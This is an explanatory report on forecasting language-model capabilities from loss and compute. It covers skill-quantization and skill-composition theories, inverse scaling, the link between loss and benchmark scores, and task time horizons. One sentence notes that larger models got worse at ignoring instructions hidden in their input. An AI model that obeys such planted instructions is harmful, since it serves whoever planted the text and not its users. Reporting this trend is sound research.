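Fine-tuning also requires worked examples, so the method only helps with an ability that someone has already thought of and can write training data for. Snell and colleagues expect the method may work less well for AI agents, which have to combine many skills. They also do not know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out something it had already learned.

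### Many separate skills behind one smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose an explanation for how loss can fall smoothly even if abilities arrive suddenly. In their account, a model learns a very large number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta, each of which is either learned or not. The average loss looks smooth because it combines many small drops.

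The argument assumes that models learn the most frequently used skills first, and that frequency follows a power law. The skill ranked k is useful on a share of tokens

p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

Suppose that each skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens where it is useful. A model that has learned the first n skills then has a reducible loss proportional to the combined frequency of all the skills it still lacks. Adding up p_k from n + 1 onwards gives

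reducible loss ∝ n^−α

which is a power law. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size, and the scaling exponent for parameters is α. If a model must see each skill a fixed number of times, the exponent for training text is α/(α + 1), because later skills are rarer and take more text to learn.

In principle, this would let researchers forecast individual abilities from how often they help predict the training text. To learn a skill half as common as another, a model would need twice as much text and, with α between 0.083 and 0.34, about 1.7 to 1.9 times as many parameters, which is a little under two doublings of compute by the 6ND rule. Scores on a benchmark would jump if it depended on one skill, or on several of similar frequency, and rise gradually if its skills varied widely in frequency.

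The theory's predictions hold on artificial data built to match its assumptions. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. Each puzzle went from unsolved to solved fairly abruptly, but the loss averaged over all the puzzles fell as a power law.

The evidence from real text is weaker. Across Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on some individual tokens dropped at one particular size, as the theory predicts for a token that needs a single skill. On most tokens, it fell at several sizes, which the theory can explain only by assuming that those tokens depend on several skills. Some of the sharp drops could also be noise, because there was only one training run per size.

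They then sorted 10,000 tokens into groups that seemed to use the same skill, based on how each token would change the model's parameters. One group, for example, contained tokens that continued a numbered sequence. From the scaling exponent of 0.083, they expected the sizes of the groups to fall with rank at a slope of −1.08. They measured −1.24 and put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. The theory's exponent is the size of the slope minus 1, so the measurement implies 0.24, almost three times the expected value. With so much uncertainty, the test could hardly have ruled the theory out.

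Scaling laws allow a sharper test of the theory. With Chinchilla's published parameter exponent of 0.34, the theory predicts a text exponent of 0.25, fairly close to the published 0.28. But the corrected fit has a parameter exponent of 0.35 and a text exponent of 0.37, while the theory predicts a clearly smaller text exponent of 0.26. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also finds that the theory usually underestimates how fast loss falls over training. It proposes a "Domino" model in which the two exponents are equal, but that model also fails in some cases.

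Michaud and colleagues consider their riskiest assumption to be that everything a model learns is discrete. They also treat skills as independent, although some probably have to be learned before others. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites more recent work in which language models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them. Frequency alone would then mispredict when a model learns a rare skill whose prerequisites are already in place.

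### Learning to combine skills

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, work out what competence a given loss guarantees. They assume that understanding a passage takes several skills, drawn at random from a long list, and that a model's errors on simple comprehension questions about the passage closely track its reducible loss.

In one example sentence, councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". A person knows that "they" means the councilmen. A model that gives each reading 50% has a loss of 0.69 nats on the question of who "they" refers to, all of it reducible. Misunderstandings like this fall in the small reducible part of the loss, so a small change in the total can matter.

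The main step limits how errors can be distributed across skills. Suppose a model misunderstands 5% of passages and each passage needs eight skills. The errors could all involve the same few skills, but they cannot be concentrated in a large share of skills, because passages mix skills at random. Whichever passages the model gets wrong, the theorem guarantees that for at least 80% of skills, it misunderstands no more than about 17% of the passages that need the skill.

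The same reasoning extends to combinations of skills. Joining passages at random into pairs produces longer passages that contain random pairs of skills and have twice as many chances of an error. If the reducible loss halves, the model is as reliable on the joined passages as it was on single ones, so the guarantee for single skills now applies to pairs. Another halving extends it to groups of four.

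Arora and Goyal summarise this by saying that scaling up tenfold doubles the number of skills a model can combine. They mean ten times the parameters and ten times the text, which is 100 times the compute, or between six and seven doublings. In their illustration, a model trained on 10 billion tokens is competent in most of 10,000 individual skills. A model 1,000 times larger, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would then be competent in most combinations of eight skills. There are about 10³² such combinations, so the model could have seen at most a tiny fraction of them in training.

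The result is a minimum, and real models could do better. It is also an average over ordinary text, so a model could remain poor at many particular combinations. The theory doesn't cover how quickly the loss falls within a specialised area such as mathematics. It predicts gradual improvement once the loss is low enough for the guarantee to apply, so it doesn't explain a sharp jump on one benchmark.

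*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur, Arora, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could combine skills in new ways. The researchers picked random skills from a list of 101, such as metaphor or a type of logical argument, and asked chatbots to use them all in a few sentences on a random topic. Most models of the time struggled with three skills, while GPT-4 did reasonably well with five. The researchers estimated that at least a third of GPT-4's correct five-skill answers used a combination of skills and topic that was absent from its training text.

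The experiment supports the claim that models can go beyond the combinations of skills they have seen. It does not test the predicted rate, because it did not measure the models' reducible loss, and the chatbots had also gone through post-training. To test the rate, researchers would need a series of base models with known losses and a count of how many skills each could combine.

### Tasks that get worse before they improve

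On some tasks, scores fall as the loss falls, a pattern known as inverse scaling. None of the forecasting curves described so far allows for this. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public competition, collected 11 tasks that showed this pattern in models trained with up to about 5.6 × 10²³ operations.

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave the same tasks to PaLM, whose largest version had used about five times as much compute. Performance still fell steadily with model size on only four tasks. On six it fell and then rose, and on one it rose throughout. They suggest that these tasks contain a distraction. One tells the model to treat "998+109" as text and give its first digit, which is 9. A very small model guesses, a medium-sized one may do the addition and answer 1, and a large enough one can follow the instruction. Performance on that task was still falling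 at PaLM's largest size, but adding one worked example to the prompt stopped the decline.

An upturn does not mean that a task is solved, since on several of the six tasks the largest PaLM model was still no better than the smallest. Average scores can also dip because fewer runs succeed, even as the successful runs keep getting better, which Zhao and colleagues found at some sizes on a counting task.

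Inverse scaling still occurs in newer models. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 of 1,485 benchmark problems (7.7%) on which models with up to 10 billion parameters beat models with at least 70 billion. The smaller models averaged 66% on these problems and the larger ones 42%, although the gap is partly due to selecting problems on which small models did better.

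A forecaster therefore cannot assume that a falling performance curve will keep falling, and cannot be certain that a rising one will keep rising. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports that on a task testing whether models ignore instructions hidden in their input, performance first improved with model size and then got worse.

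## When models with equal loss differ in ability

Every conversion from loss to benchmark scores assumes that two models with the same loss can do about the same things. If they can't, a forecaster could predict the loss exactly and still get the score wrong. The assumption holds well for models trained on the same data, even when they differ in size or design, but is much less reliable when the data differ. Some experiments have also found that models with equal loss can improve by different amounts with further training.

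### Models from many developers

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared 31 public base models from many organisations. They measured each model's loss in bits per character, which is close to bits per byte, on web pages, code and mathematics papers, using at least about 100 million characters of each. They chose the newest text available so that the models were unlikely to have trained on it. They then compared each model's loss with its scores on 12 benchmarks of general knowledge, programming and mathematics.

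The average score rose almost in a straight line as the loss fell, with a correlation of −0.93 (−1 would be a perfect line). The line also fitted two models with unusual designs, Mixtral and Jamba. The models' scores typically lay 3.1 points from the line, so two models with the same loss would typically score about 4.4 points apart, if their deviations from the line are independent.

The result depended on matching the text to the benchmark. MMLU scores had a correlation of −0.89 with loss on web pages and −0.93 with loss on textbooks, which are closer to MMLU's subjects. The correlation was much weaker between mathematics scores and loss on web pages, and between knowledge scores and loss on code.

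Some models scored well above the line. The Deepseek-coder models did so on two programming tests, and Huang and colleagues suspect that the models' training data included private material similar to the tests. The Qwen models did so in mathematics, and there were signs that they had trained on benchmark questions, including some from the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. The researchers left Qwen out of the mathematics correlation, which is reasonable for a study of general ability but removes a case in which unusual training data raised scores above what loss would predict.

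The line relating loss to scores may also be slightly curved. For *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave different base models the same short additional training before testing them on code, so that unfamiliar question formats would not distort the comparison. Scores followed the logarithm of the loss, so equal gains in score came from equal percentage reductions in loss, rather than from equal reductions in bits as on a straight line.

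### Changing one part of the recipe at a time

Public models differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can't show which differences matter. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) changed one part of the training recipe at a time and analysed more than 6,000 checkpoints. For each recipe, they plotted task loss (the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions) against loss on general text. If a change left the models on the same curve, it had not affected how loss on general text converts into task loss.

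Changing the training data moved the curve substantially. Changing the tokenizer or replacing a transformer with Mamba, which processes text without attention, moved it only slightly. Model size, the length of text a model could take in, and the training settings made almost no difference.

The table gives results for three transformers with 417 million parameters, each trained on about 8 billion tokens from a different collection. FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages selected for their educational value. All losses are in nats per token.

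| Training data | Average loss on five general texts | Average task loss | Task loss on MMLU | Task loss on HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.02 |
| C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 2.95 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 | 3.26 |

The FineWeb-Edu and C4 models had the same average loss on general text, but their average task losses differed by 0.74 nats. The Pile model had the lowest general loss of the three but still did worse than the FineWeb-Edu model on the tasks. By contrast, a transformer and a Mamba model of similar size, trained on the same data, had losses on that data within 0.02 nats of each other and average task losses within 0.18 nats.

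MMLU accounts for most of the 0.74 nats. Without it, the gap between the FineWeb-Edu and C4 models would be about 0.16 nats, no larger than the gap between the transformer and Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu. But this smaller average combines differences in both directions, since the FineWeb-Edu model did better on both sets of ARC science questions and the C4 model did better on HellaSwag and the physical reasoning test PIQA. Training data therefore affects which tasks a model is good at as well as how good it is overall.

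These models were small, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured task loss rather than accuracy. Their curves fitted ARC-Challenge well even for Mamba models that never beat chance on it, so models with closely matched task loss may still differ in accuracy. In their 2026 study of small models, Lourie and colleagues plotted accuracy on ARC-Easy and similar tests against pretraining loss. The points for their two arrangements of normalization layers followed the same trend.

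Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, tested a change that developers increasingly face as new text runs short. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on Dolma-3, an open text collection. Some runs saw each document once and some saw it up to 64 times. Others added paraphrases that a small language model had written, recasting each document as questions and answers, for example, or as a table. To predict the loss, the researchers extended the Chinchilla formula:

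L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

D is the number of new tokens, and D′ is the number of repeated or paraphrased ones. The factor η is the value of a repeated or paraphrased token relative to a new one, and it falls as the model grows and as D′ increases. A developer who knows η can work out how much the extra training will reduce loss.

In these experiments, models that reached a given loss by repeating text scored about as well as models that reached it with new text. When the researchers plotted average accuracy on five benchmarks against loss, runs of every size and with both methods fell on a single curve. Benchmarks that were too hard for such small models, including GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval, gave the same result when scored by task loss. Qin and colleagues conclude that validation loss predicts ability whatever the training setting, but every run drew on the same source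 collection, so the experiment did not test whether switching to a different collection would change the relationship between loss and scores.

### How many benchmarks follow the loss

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to the 46 tasks from which Gadre and colleagues had selected 17 for their forecasts of average error. They counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line once the loss had been transformed, for example by an exponential. Only 18 of the 46, or 39%, met that standard. The other 28 were irregular in one of five ways:

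- Inverse: scores fell as the loss fell.
- Nonmonotonic: scores changed direction at least once.
- Noisy: scores followed a trend but scattered widely around it.
- Trendless: scores had no clear relation to the loss.
- Breakthrough: scores stayed flat and then climbed steeply, so an S-shaped curve fitted better than a line.

The 39% is not the share of tasks on which equal loss means equal ability, because a curve of score against loss can bend, fall or jump while every model still lies on it. In experiments by Du and colleagues, MMLU scores stayed at chance and then rose sharply, at the same loss for models of three sizes. Scores on such a task are hard to forecast from small models, but two models with equal loss still score similarly. Wide scatter around the curve is more direct evidence that models with equal loss can differ in ability, although some of the scatter comes from the benchmarks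 themselves.

The irregular shapes can also change with the experimental setup. The 2025 paper compared ten tasks that appeared both in Gadre's experiments and in a separate set of training runs called DataDecide. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in Gadre's results but improved smoothly in DataDecide's. The two projects used different model designs and prompts, and Gadre's version of the test offered fewer answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, DataDecide's models seemed to show no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range. The trend was clearer in Gadre's models, which covered a wider range. The researchers excluded one of the ten tasks, SIQA, because a version of the testing software had marked the wrong answers as correct.

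The 39% figure would change with a different choice of tasks, models or prompts. But these were well-known benchmarks and ordinary training collections, so a forecaster can't assume that scores on an unchecked benchmark will follow a simple curve.

### Which text the loss is measured on

Researchers cannot compare models trained on different collections by each model's loss on its own training data, because some text is easier to predict. They have to measure loss on a common text, and Lourie and colleagues found that the choice of text can decide which training data looks better. They compared Gadre's models trained on C4 with those trained on RedPajama, measuring loss on C4 and on a collection of code in 100 programming languages.

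| Benchmark | Plotted against loss on C4 | Plotted against loss on code |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | The two training sets look equally good | C4 looks much better |
| CoQA (questions about a passage, asked in conversation) | RedPajama looks better | C4 looks better |

The models and their scores are the same in both columns. A likely explanation is that RedPajama contains a lot of code and C4 very little. Suppose two models, one trained on each collection, both score 50% on HellaSwag and have a loss of 3.0 on C4, but the C4 model has a loss of 2.5 on code and the RedPajama model 1.5. The two collections look equally good when compared by loss on C4, but C4 looks better when they are compared by loss on code, because its model reached 50% at a much higher loss. The RedPajama model has actually learned to predict code better, which HellaSwag does not test.

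### Translating a loss from one dataset to another

The effect of changing the data is often regular enough to predict. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 88 models on each of six collections, ranging from web pages to pure code. They paired models that had the same number of parameters and training tokens but had learned from different collections, and compared the losses of each pair on their respective training data. The losses followed this relation:

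L₁ − E₁ = K × (L₀ − E₀)^κ

L₀ and L₁ are the losses on the old and new collections, and E₀ and E₁ are the irreducible losses. K and κ are constants fitted to each pair of collections. The formula converts one reducible loss into another.

If the reducible loss on the old data falls as a power of compute, the reducible loss on the new data does too, with its scaling exponent multiplied by the exponent κ. The fitted values of κ ranged from 0.88 to 1.13, so a doubling of compute that removes 10% of the reducible loss on one collection would remove between 8.9% and 11.2% on another. K varied more, from 0.55 to 1.72, so the collections differed more in how much reducible loss a model of a given size had left than in how fast further compute removed it.

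This relation lets a developer reuse old experiments. Brandfonbrener and colleagues combined 88 training runs on an old dataset with only eight on a new one. The resulting scaling laws explained about 99% of the variation in loss on the new data, nearly as much as laws fitted to all 88 runs on that data. Laws fitted to the eight runs alone explained between 45% and 98%. The relation also held for models with 3.3 billion parameters, which used 20 times the compute of the largest runs in the fit.

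A similar formula relates a single model's loss on its training data to its loss on other text, but with a higher minimum. A model trained only on English web pages would level off at a loss on code well above what a model trained on code could reach. As the web loss fell, each further reduction also improved the loss on code by less. On multiple-choice benchmarks, however, each further reduction in training loss usually lowered task loss by more. The researchers suggest that such questions resemble rare parts of the training text, which models learn late.

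The method relies on uncertain estimates of irreducible loss, and it predicts only task loss, which a forecaster still has to convert into accuracy.

### Equal loss before further training

The evidence so far comes from base models tested without further training. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) instead studied how useful models become after further training. They worked mainly with artificial languages generated by known rules, so they could calculate the irreducible loss exactly and train models until they nearly reached it. The models learned to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. They then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activations to test whether it could recover a sentence's grammatical structure.

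| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Trained to transfer badly | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of the exact probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The first two models had the same design and almost the same loss, but their accuracy differed by about seven points. The researchers had trained the second with an added objective meant to make its internal signals less useful. The third, a hypothetical model that looks up the right probabilities, had the best possible loss but the worst accuracy, because looking up the probability of every word does not require a reusable representation of grammar.

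In ordinary training, too, some models kept getting better at the classification tasks after their loss had stopped falling, and larger models beat smaller ones with almost the same loss by 2.0 to 6.9 points, depending on the dataset. Liu and colleagues link these differences to flatness, meaning how little the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the randomness in ordinary training pushes a model towards flatter solutions once it has reached the lowest loss. In their experiments, flatter models also did better on the tasks.

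We can infer little about practice from the seven-point gap, because no frontier model is known to be close to the irreducible loss of real text and nobody trains one to transfer badly on purpose. Two later studies are more realistic. *Nexus* (2026) changed the algorithm that adjusts the parameters and reported nearly the same pretraining loss but better benchmark results, in models with up to 3 billion parameters. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small. Models with similar losses sometimes performed differently on later tasks, and in three of the five groups, some models did worse than others that had a higher loss. Overall, models with lower loss still tended to perform better.

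Masked models of chemical formulas are a more extreme case, though from a distant field. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) kept training a model while its pretraining loss fell steadily. But on 26 of 36 tasks, classifiers and other simple predictors built on its internal signals tended to get worse. Flatness did not reliably predict the results there either.

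These findings matter because developers post-train nearly all commercial models. Of two base models with equal loss, one might gain more from post-training than the other, even if both receive the same amount of reinforcement learning.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies held different things fixed and measured ability in different ways.

| Study | Training data | Measure of ability | Models with equal loss |
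|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Different for each developer | Average scores, with loss on matching text | Usually within a few points |
| Mayilvahanan and colleagues | Held fixed, then changed | Task loss | Similar on the same data, often different otherwise |
| Qin and colleagues | One collection, repeated or paraphrased | Average scores and task loss | Similar |
| Lourie and colleagues, 2025 | Several collections | Scores on single tasks | Depends on the task and the held-out text |
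| Liu and colleagues | Held fixed, mostly artificial | Accuracy after further training | Different |

The first two rows seem to conflict, since Huang's models lay close to one line even though their developers used different training data. Measuring loss on text matched to each skill probably explains much of this. A developer who adds code to the training data lowers the model's loss on code and raises its programming scores, so the model stays near the line as it improves. Loss on one general text would not have reflected the change. The developers' training data may also have been more alike than FineWeb-Edu and C4, because most companies train general-purpose models on broad mixtures of web pages, books and code.

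Averaging across tasks helps too, because a model's unusual strengths and weaknesses on single tasks partly cancel. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that benchmark results were much noisier than loss in models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Huang's single benchmarks still had correlations of about −0.9 with loss, but they were established tests on which well-trained models already did well. Many of the 46 tasks in the 2025 re-analysis were harder for the small models tested on them.

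Any correlation also depends heavily on the range of losses among the models. Huang's figures imply that the scores predicted by the line had a standard deviation of about 8 points, while the actual scores had a scatter of 3.1 points around the line. If the models had covered only a quarter of that range of losses, with the same scatter, the correlation would have weakened from −0.93 to about −0.5. Loss is therefore good for telling a weak model from a strong one, but much worse for ranking models of similar strength, such as the leading models from competing companies.

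The disagreement about model size is harder to settle. Liu's larger models did better than smaller ones at equal loss, but Du's and Mayilvahanan's did not. This could be because Liu's models were close to the lowest possible loss, or because they had further training before the test. None of these experiments tested whether large base models with equal loss gain equally from modern post-training.

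### When a laboratory changes its data

Developers usually change their training data from one generation of models to the next. Lourie and colleagues (2026) use loss to compare model designs but warn that changing the data breaks the link between loss and ability. So a developer who has fitted a curve from loss to benchmark scores for models trained on the old data can't assume the curve applies to the new model.

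Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried to predict the task loss of a 3.3-billion-parameter model trained on a new data collection from the results of a model of the same size, trained with the same compute on an old one. Assuming that the two models would have the same task loss gave an average error of 9% on HellaSwag and 25% on ARC-Easy. Using eight small runs on the new data to translate the old model's training loss into a prediction for the new model cut the errors to 1.6% and 10%. The small runs take little compute compared with a full training run, but the error remains substantial on some benchmarks.

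The error can go in either direction. If the new data contain more material like the benchmarks, scores will rise more than expected from the loss, as may have happened with Qwen in mathematics. If the new data are closer to the held-out text, the loss will fall without a matching gain in general ability. A company that measures loss on code, as OpenAI does in its published record, could lower it by training on more code without making the model any better at history. Measuring loss on several kinds of text would help reveal such a shift.

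Changing the training data also makes effective compute ambiguous. Suppose a new dataset leaves the loss the same at every compute budget but lets models reach the old benchmark scores with a quarter of the compute. Effective compute has then risen fourfold, or two doublings, when measured by scores, but has not changed when measured by loss. Estimates of algorithmic progress based on loss alone would miss this improvement, and combining them with a curve fitted to older models would produce score forecasts that were too low.

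## From loss and compute to task length and overall capability

A model can answer short benchmark questions well and still fail at longer work, because one early mistake can spoil everything that follows. Forecasters therefore also track how long a task a model can complete, and combine many benchmarks into single capability scores. Published estimates suggest that models with twice the training compute can complete tasks about 1.4 to 1.6 times as long. If the error rate on each step fell only as fast as the reducible loss, those tasks would be only about 1.1 times as long.

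### Small errors over many steps

The exact-match formula works for steps as well as tokens. If any mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right with probability s completes a task of n steps with probability sⁿ. Setting this to one half and solving for n gives the length of task that the model completes half the time:

n = ln 0.5 / ln s ≈ 0.69 / (1 − s)

The approximation works when s is close to 1. Since 1 − s is the error rate, halving the error rate doubles the length.

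| Error rate per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 2 |
| 1% | 69 | 22 |
| 0.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 223 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that short benchmarks can make progress look slower than it is. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% would barely show on a test of single steps, but it doubles the 50% length from 69 steps to 138. The length doubles four times, from one step to 16, as accuracy per step rises from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and then 96%, so each doubling requires a smaller gain in accuracy than the one before.

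*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) connects the formula to compute. If the error rate per step falls as a power of compute, the task length rises as the same power:

error rate ∝ C^−a, so length ∝ C^a

A doubling of compute then multiplies the length by 2^a.

### How models behave on long tasks

The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues made these assumptions only to derive the formula, and their experiments contradict the assumption of a constant error rate.

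Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers. On each turn it was given one word and had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so it tests only whether a model can keep carrying out simple instructions. The models came from the open Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

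All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best model's chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns, which implies an average error rate of at least 4.5% per turn. Larger models went much longer without a mistake than smaller ones, even when both started out almost perfect.

Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. The researchers showed this by replacing a model's past answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history had, the worse the model did on turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect on turn 100 when the history had no errors, but errors hurt them too. Reasoning versions of Qwen3, which were trained with reinforcement learning to think before answering, did just as well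 when every earlier answer was wrong.

In another test, the models had to add up a list of numbers in one reply, and the score was the longest list each model got right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the simple formula, the first two results correspond to error rates of about 0.010% and 0.052% per step. A difference that small would not show up on most benchmarks, even though GPT-5's list was five times as long as Claude 4 Sonnet's.

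Real work departs further from the formula because many mistakes can be undone but a few cannot. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an AI agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two of them, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent's workspace. Retries can also turn a 20-step task into an 80-step one, so a long run may be a sign of errors rather than of a demanding task.

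A model that corrects its own mistakes can complete longer tasks without becoming more accurate at each step. If it repairs nine out of ten mistakes, only a tenth remain, and it can complete tasks about ten times as long. Halving the error rate would still double the length of task it can complete, provided it kept repairing the same share of its mistakes.

Failures are not independent either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined repeated attempts by the same model at the same software task. If each attempt had succeeded or failed independently, at the success rate expected for a task of that length, about 60% of the sets of attempts would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Whether a model succeeds therefore depends heavily on the particular task, and less on whether it happens to slip at some step.

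### Task length per doubling of compute

Because steps are so hard to count, METR measures a task by how long it takes a person. Its current collection has 228 software tasks. Software engineers attempted each one, typically about four times, and METR averaged the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks it had too few valid times and used an expert's figure instead. Each AI model then attempts the tasks, usually several times each, and METR fits a curve to the results:

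ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes, and α and β are fitted constants. The time horizon is the t at which p is 50%, which is about 4 minutes for GPT-4.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports METR's updated trend, in which the longest time horizon of any model doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, and every 131 days from 2023 onwards. These doubling times are measured in days, and compute grew over the same period, so working out how much each doubling of compute contributed requires a separate comparison.

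The simplest attempt to relate training compute to task length is a LessWrong post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*. It plots METR's time horizons against Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and finds that the horizon rose as compute to the power 0.694. That is about 5 times per tenfold increase in compute, or 1.6 times per doubling.

The title includes "kind of" because newer models also had better algorithms. Qwen2 72B, for example, used about the same compute as GPT-3.5 but has a much longer time horizon. The fit was loose, with an R² of 0.73 (1 would be a perfect fit), and time horizon followed release date more closely than compute. Compute estimates were missing for several important models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3. With GPT models alone, the exponent fell to 0.509, which means time horizon grew 1.4 times per doubling of compute, but that fit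 has only four data points.

Whitfill and colleagues separated the effect of compute from that of algorithms by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose training methods barely changed with size. They estimated that time horizon grows as effective compute raised to the power γ = 0.454, so doubling compute with unchanged algorithms multiplies the horizon by 1.37.

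A single slope fitted their 30 data points well, with an R² of 0.95 after they adjusted for model family, benchmark, and how each model split its compute between parameters and training text. But they inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. The Llama horizons came from METR's own tasks, but they measured these less carefully than METR usually does. The gains also seemed to shrink for the largest models, so 1.37 may be too high for further doublings.

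Their theory gives a second conversion, for all the compute that a developer spends on research and training. It assumes that algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments, and that each improvement is harder to find than the last. If compute for experiments and training grows together, algorithms and the time horizon both improve at rates proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving that rate would halve the growth rate of the horizon. OpenAI's total compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025, so each doubling of compute corresponded to roughly a doubling of the horizon. This factor of roughly two is higher than 1.37 because it includes the gains from better algorithms that experiments produced.

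The assumption about experiments can be disputed. Whitfill's team calculates that if research staff matter too, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. If AI systems could speed up research without more compute, the proportional rule would no longer hold.

### Combining many benchmarks into one score

Time horizon covers mainly software work. To measure general capability, researchers look for a scale that many benchmarks share.

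Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 public base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. They used a standard statistical method to find the weighted combinations of scores that best distinguished the models. The first combination, roughly a measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together for about 97%. Within each family, general ability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

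capability = θ × ln(compute) + ν

The constants θ and ν differ between families because some families turn compute into capability more efficiently. To compare models across families, the researchers asked how much compute a Llama 2 model would need to match each model. This amounts to measuring effective compute by benchmark scores instead of loss.

The combined scores also predicted results on harder tests. A curve fitted to weaker models accurately predicted GPT-4's results on two collections of tasks for AI agents, and programming ability was especially important to the prediction. In May 2024 the team published forecasts for future models on several tasks where performance is known to jump suddenly, and later models such as Llama 3.1 405B matched them. One weakness of the scale is that it levels off as models approach full marks on the eight benchmarks, because each combined score is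 a weighted sum of percentages.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this by allowing for how hard each benchmark is. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the original method, which assumes that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model scores 73% when its capability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% when it is two units above.

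The researchers estimated all the constants together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Epoch AI now uses a statistical model that also estimates the uncertainty of each score.

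One number cannot describe a model fully. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a programming benchmark than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark that involved images. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field.

To see what compute contributes, Ho, Denain and colleagues compared models within three Llama generations. Capability rose by an average of 0.168 units for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, or 0.116 units per doubling. They also found a formula linking capability to time horizon:

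time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The time-horizon formula gives 3.8 minutes for GPT-4, close to METR's own figure. Combining the two results, a doubling of compute multiplies the time horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.116), or about 1.5. This combination does not appear in the paper. The three Llama generations gave slopes from 0.12 to 0.20 per unit of ln(compute), which would mean 1.4 to 1.7 times per doubling. Each generation had only four models, and the time-horizon formula came from a different set of models, many of which had much more post-training.

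The current index gives a similar result. Epoch AI scores the Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters at 115.4, 125.5 and 129.0. All three trained on the same text, so compute grew in proportion to size, and the index rose by about 2.4 points per doubling of compute. According to Epoch AI, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of time horizon when the index launched. At that rate, each doubling of compute multiplies the time horizon by about 1.4. The gain was 3.2 points per doubling between the two smaller models and 1.4 between the two larger ones, which fits the levelling off that Whitfill's team saw. But each score is uncertain by several points, and training all three models on the same amount of text puts the largest at a disadvantage.

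### Standard deviations of human ability

Another approach compares the gain with differences in ability between people. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, estimates that ten times the effective compute improves a model by about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability within a profession. That is about 0.36 standard deviations per doubling, enough to take someone from the middle of a profession to about the 64th percentile. Greenblatt supposes that the same tenfold increase would also allow three times as many copies of the model, each running 1.25 times as fast.

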